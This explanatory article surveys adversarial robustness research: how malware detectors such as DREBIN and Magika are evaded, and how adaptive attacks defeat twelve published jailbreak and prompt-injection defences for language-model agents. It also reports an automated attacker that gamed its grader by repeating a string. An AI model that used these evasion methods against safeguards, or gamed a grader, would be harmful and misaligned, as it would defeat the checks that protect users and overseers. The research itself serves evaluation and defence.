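The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Those requirements include measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Under a 2026 amendment, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes intended changes and how the maker will test them. Once the Food and Drug Administration authorizes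 the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

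## Does the argument hold for malware detectors and language models?

Most of the experiments so far use small pictures and an attacker who shifts each pixel by a few gray levels. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that such setups are mostly "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need changes that people cannot notice, and found no compelling example. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind, and someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

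Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a related objection about method in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, writing that actual attackers "use simple tactics". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Outsiders normally can't access such a detector's weights, and changes that need no knowledge of the model are much easier to make.

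### What a small perturbation set can still show

Let $S$ be a norm-bounded set around an input, and $T$ the set of everything a real attacker could submit instead. If $T$ contains all of $S$, then

$$\max_{x' \in T} L(\theta, x', y) \;\ge\; \max_{x' \in S} L(\theta, x', y),$$

so robust accuracy against the real attacker cannot exceed robust accuracy on $S$. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 also has 0.0% against anyone who can make those changes and others besides. A high score doesn't carry over, because $T$ may contain errors that lie outside $S$.

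This argument supports Carlini and colleagues' use of norm limits as a first test, but only if a real attacker can make the same small changes. With programs, the attacker often can't, because many small changes would break the file.

Norm-bounded tests also start from a randomly drawn test input, while a real attacker can often choose which input to start from. Suppose a detector withstands attack on 90% of malicious files, and an attacker has 20 different files that do the same job. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the detector stops all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

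The objection about gradients is weaker. Testers use gradients to find errors efficiently, but the errors exist whether or not an attacker computes anything, and someone using simple tactics may find them by chance. The realism objection is stronger against defences that reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a stop-sign classifier is better if it resists tiny changes but misses more ordinary signs.

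### Programs that must still run

Malware authors are real attackers, often with money at stake. They can change a file by any amount as long as it still runs and does its damage. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) points out that people decide whether an altered picture still shows a cat, but a malicious file can work without anyone looking at it. Changing 100 bytes is therefore not inherently more conspicuous than changing 10. The paper still counts changed bytes, as a measure of how difficult the attack is.

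The modified program must still run, which rules out many small changes, since a random edit to a program's code can easily break it. PGD's projection step has no simple equivalent here, because no formula gives the nearest working program. Researchers instead compile a list of changes known to preserve a program's behaviour, most of which only add material. The list covers only part of what an attacker could do, so the detection rate under these attacks is an upper bound on the rate under all possible attacks, like robust accuracy estimated by attack.

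Many detectors classify a program by features extracted from it rather than by reading the program itself. DREBIN, an Android detector from 2014, converts an app into yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a particular permission or contains a particular network address. One recent training set produced 1,461,078 features. An attacker allowed to change 25 of them can choose from about $10^{129}$ combinations, although some combinations may not correspond to a working app.

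*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports the results of a 2025 competition that tested Android malware detectors against two kinds of attack. In one test, the attacker changed the feature list directly and could query the detector without limit. In the other, the attacker altered the apps themselves but knew neither the model nor its features. The table shows the share of malicious apps detected. Each of the four detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless apps.

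| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 100 features changed | Apps altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | not tested |
| SecSVM (DREBIN with more even weights) | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

Without an attack, the four detection rates differ by at most five percentage points. DREBIN caught 966 of 1,250 malicious apps, but only six after 25 feature changes and one after 50.

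Overall accuracy would not have reflected most of this collapse. When nine in ten apps are harmless, DREBIN's accuracy is 97.4% without an attack and would still be 89.7% if it detected no malware.

The training apps date from 2017 to 2019 and the test apps from 2020 to 2022, so the first column already includes some loss from ageing. DREBIN came first in a separate part of the competition that measured how well detectors coped with newer apps, but that result did not predict its performance under attack. However, *REPLICANT* (2026), which ran 379,680 attacks on Android detectors, notes that malware changes over time partly because malware writers are trying to avoid detection. Newer test data can therefore contain some evasion, though not necessarily evasion aimed at the detector under test.

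DeepTrust's results should be read with more caution, because its designers wrote the paper and the competition used a standard attack. DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of networks, and the attacker can't tell which one gave the answer. Its designers say this hinders the attacker's step-by-step search. Several image defences also hindered this kind of search without removing the errors, and adaptive attacks later defeated them. The 77.7% in the last column is especially uncertain, because that attacker knew nothing about the detector.

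### Thirty Windows detectors

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 Windows malware detectors trained on the same roughly 600,000 files. It measures performance on unaltered files with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. It measures robustness as the area under the curve of detection rate against the number of bytes changed, scaled to between 0 and 1. The attacks used up to 500 queries and no gradients.

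| Detector | F1 on unaltered files | Robustness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER GBDT | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

EMBER GBDT uses features that experts designed, while the other four learn from the raw bytes. ResNet18 treats the file as a picture, and even the weakest attacks in the benchmark evaded it.

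BBDnn's high score may reflect the choice of attacks more than the detector's robustness. BBDnn reads only about 100 kilobytes of each file, so it misses much of the content the attacks insert. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it an advantage. An attack designed for BBDnn could target the part it reads.

The benchmark also included detectors built to provide certificates. The certifiable versions of BBDnn scored between 0.45 and 0.62, below the ordinary version's 0.79, even though Ponte and colleagues had the resources to test them only with files made to fool other detectors. These scores don't contradict the certificates, because the certificates cover small changes and some of the attacks inserted megabytes.

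### A detector in use

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and route it to a suitable malware scanner. Google reported that Magika improved file-type identification by 12% over the earlier rules. But the more accurate component gave attackers a new target. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases. Google has since deployed a hardened version, and changing 50 bytes fooled it only 20% of the time.

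These rates are for the router alone, not the scanners behind it. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also got test files past the whole system. The comparison overstates the effect of hardening, because the first attacker had the exact weights of the deployed model and the second did not. The attack used gradients, which was practical because Google had published those weights. So the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients describes past behaviour, and it could stop being true wherever a gradient attack becomes the easiest option.

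### Searching through strings of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000, an attacker who adds 20 tokens can choose from $128{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{102}$ strings. This set is far smaller than the $10^{3780}$ variants of a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, but it is harder to search.

An attack can't change a token by a small amount the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a gradient shows how to change those numbers to raise the loss. The resulting list usually matches no token in the vocabulary, so the attack has to substitute a real token. The gradient may poorly predict how a change that large affects the loss.

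*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one widely used gradient attack takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a single 20-token string. PGD on an image typically takes 7 to 100 steps from each starting point. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that white-box attacks could generally break undefended image models completely, while automated attacks on language models often fail even without a defence. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. AI agents have since designed stronger gradient attacks, which narrows this gap by an unknown amount.

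### Deciding whether an attack worked

One run of an image classifier shows whether its answer differs from the label, but with a language model someone has to decide whether a long answer is harmful, or whether an AI agent did what the attacker wanted. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field turned to language models. The goal also varies between benchmarks, some of which count copyright compliance as a security property.

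Testers usually use another model, called a grader, to decide whether an attack succeeded, and graders make mistakes. The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely the grader is to wrongly count one as a success. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, and an attack makes up to 100 attempts, stopping at the first one the grader accepts. If the errors are independent, the attack will appear to succeed about 63% of the time against a model that never fails.

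An attack that learns from a grader's scores can also exploit the grader's errors. Nasr and colleagues found that, in one experiment, their automated attacker learned to earn high scores by repeating a string many times, which gave no information about the defence. They therefore checked their reported attacks by hand. A grader can also overlook real failures, which makes the model appear more robust than it is.

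### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* tests twelve published defences for language models. Some defend against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. The others defend against prompt injections, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email redirect an agent that reads it. Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

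Nasr and colleagues tried four kinds of adaptive attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and attacks by more than 500 human participants in a competition. For each defence, they chose the methods that seemed most promising.

Eight of the defences target prompt injection in agents that use tools. The table compares a fixed attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, with the adaptive search, which could make up to 800 queries per test case. All rows use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

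| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
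| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 5% | 96% | 73% |

Nasr and colleagues measured the fixed-attack rates themselves, so these rates can differ from the published ones. MetaSecAlign's designers, for example, reported a rate of 2%.

The other four defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, which adds a protective prompt to prevent jailbreaks, and in 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model for the same purpose. StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, failed in every case tested. So did Data Sentinel, a detector whose designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

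PIGuard held up best in the table, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it. Some of its apparent robustness may come from blocking harmless text along with the attacks.

Spotlighting did help on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, where it reduced the search's success rate from 75% without a defence to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would raise these rates, but they did not run one.

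They also left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their test cases, an attack on such an agent is guaranteed to fail because the text can't change the plan. This is more like a certificate than like the defences in the table, and it has a similar drawback, since many useful tasks require an agent to decide what to do after reading something.

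### What fixed prompt sets miss

A fixed set of prompts, like a set of altered images saved from past attacks, tests a model only against the attacks that produced it. The fixed attack failed in all 80 test cases against GPT-5 Mini without any defence. By the rule of three, that attack's success rate on similar cases is below about 4%, at 95% confidence. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases.

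Fixed prompts can also overstate how much a defence helps. Compared with the Llama model it came from, MetaSecAlign cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 35% to 5% and raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57% to 73%. Under the adaptive search, however, the attack success rate fell only from 100% to 96%. The training did make the search take more queries, with the median for successful attacks rising from 14 to 37.

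Averaging over attempts can be just as misleading. In the human competition, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. If each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Measured robustness also depends on the attacker. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the competition and the automated search covered, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each combination and the search ran only once. But a tester who relied on the search alone would have counted nine of the 29 as safe. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the success rates themselves are weak evidence about current systems.

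### Fine-tuning and refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and customers often fine-tune these models for particular jobs. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, tested whether the refusals survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers not designed to weaken refusals. The model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of 330 harmful requests before fine-tuning and to 16.1% afterwards. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

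A benchmark of ordinary tasks contains no harmful requests, so its score can stay the same or rise while refusals weaken, just as held-out accuracy rose in the fine-tuned image classifiers that lost their robustness. These experiments needed no attacker because the harmful requests were plain and fixed. GPT-4 graded the responses, so the exact rates depend on its judgement, but it graded each model both before and after. Like other regression suites, a fixed set of harmful requests can catch a loss of this size but can't show that the refusals are as hard to get around as before.
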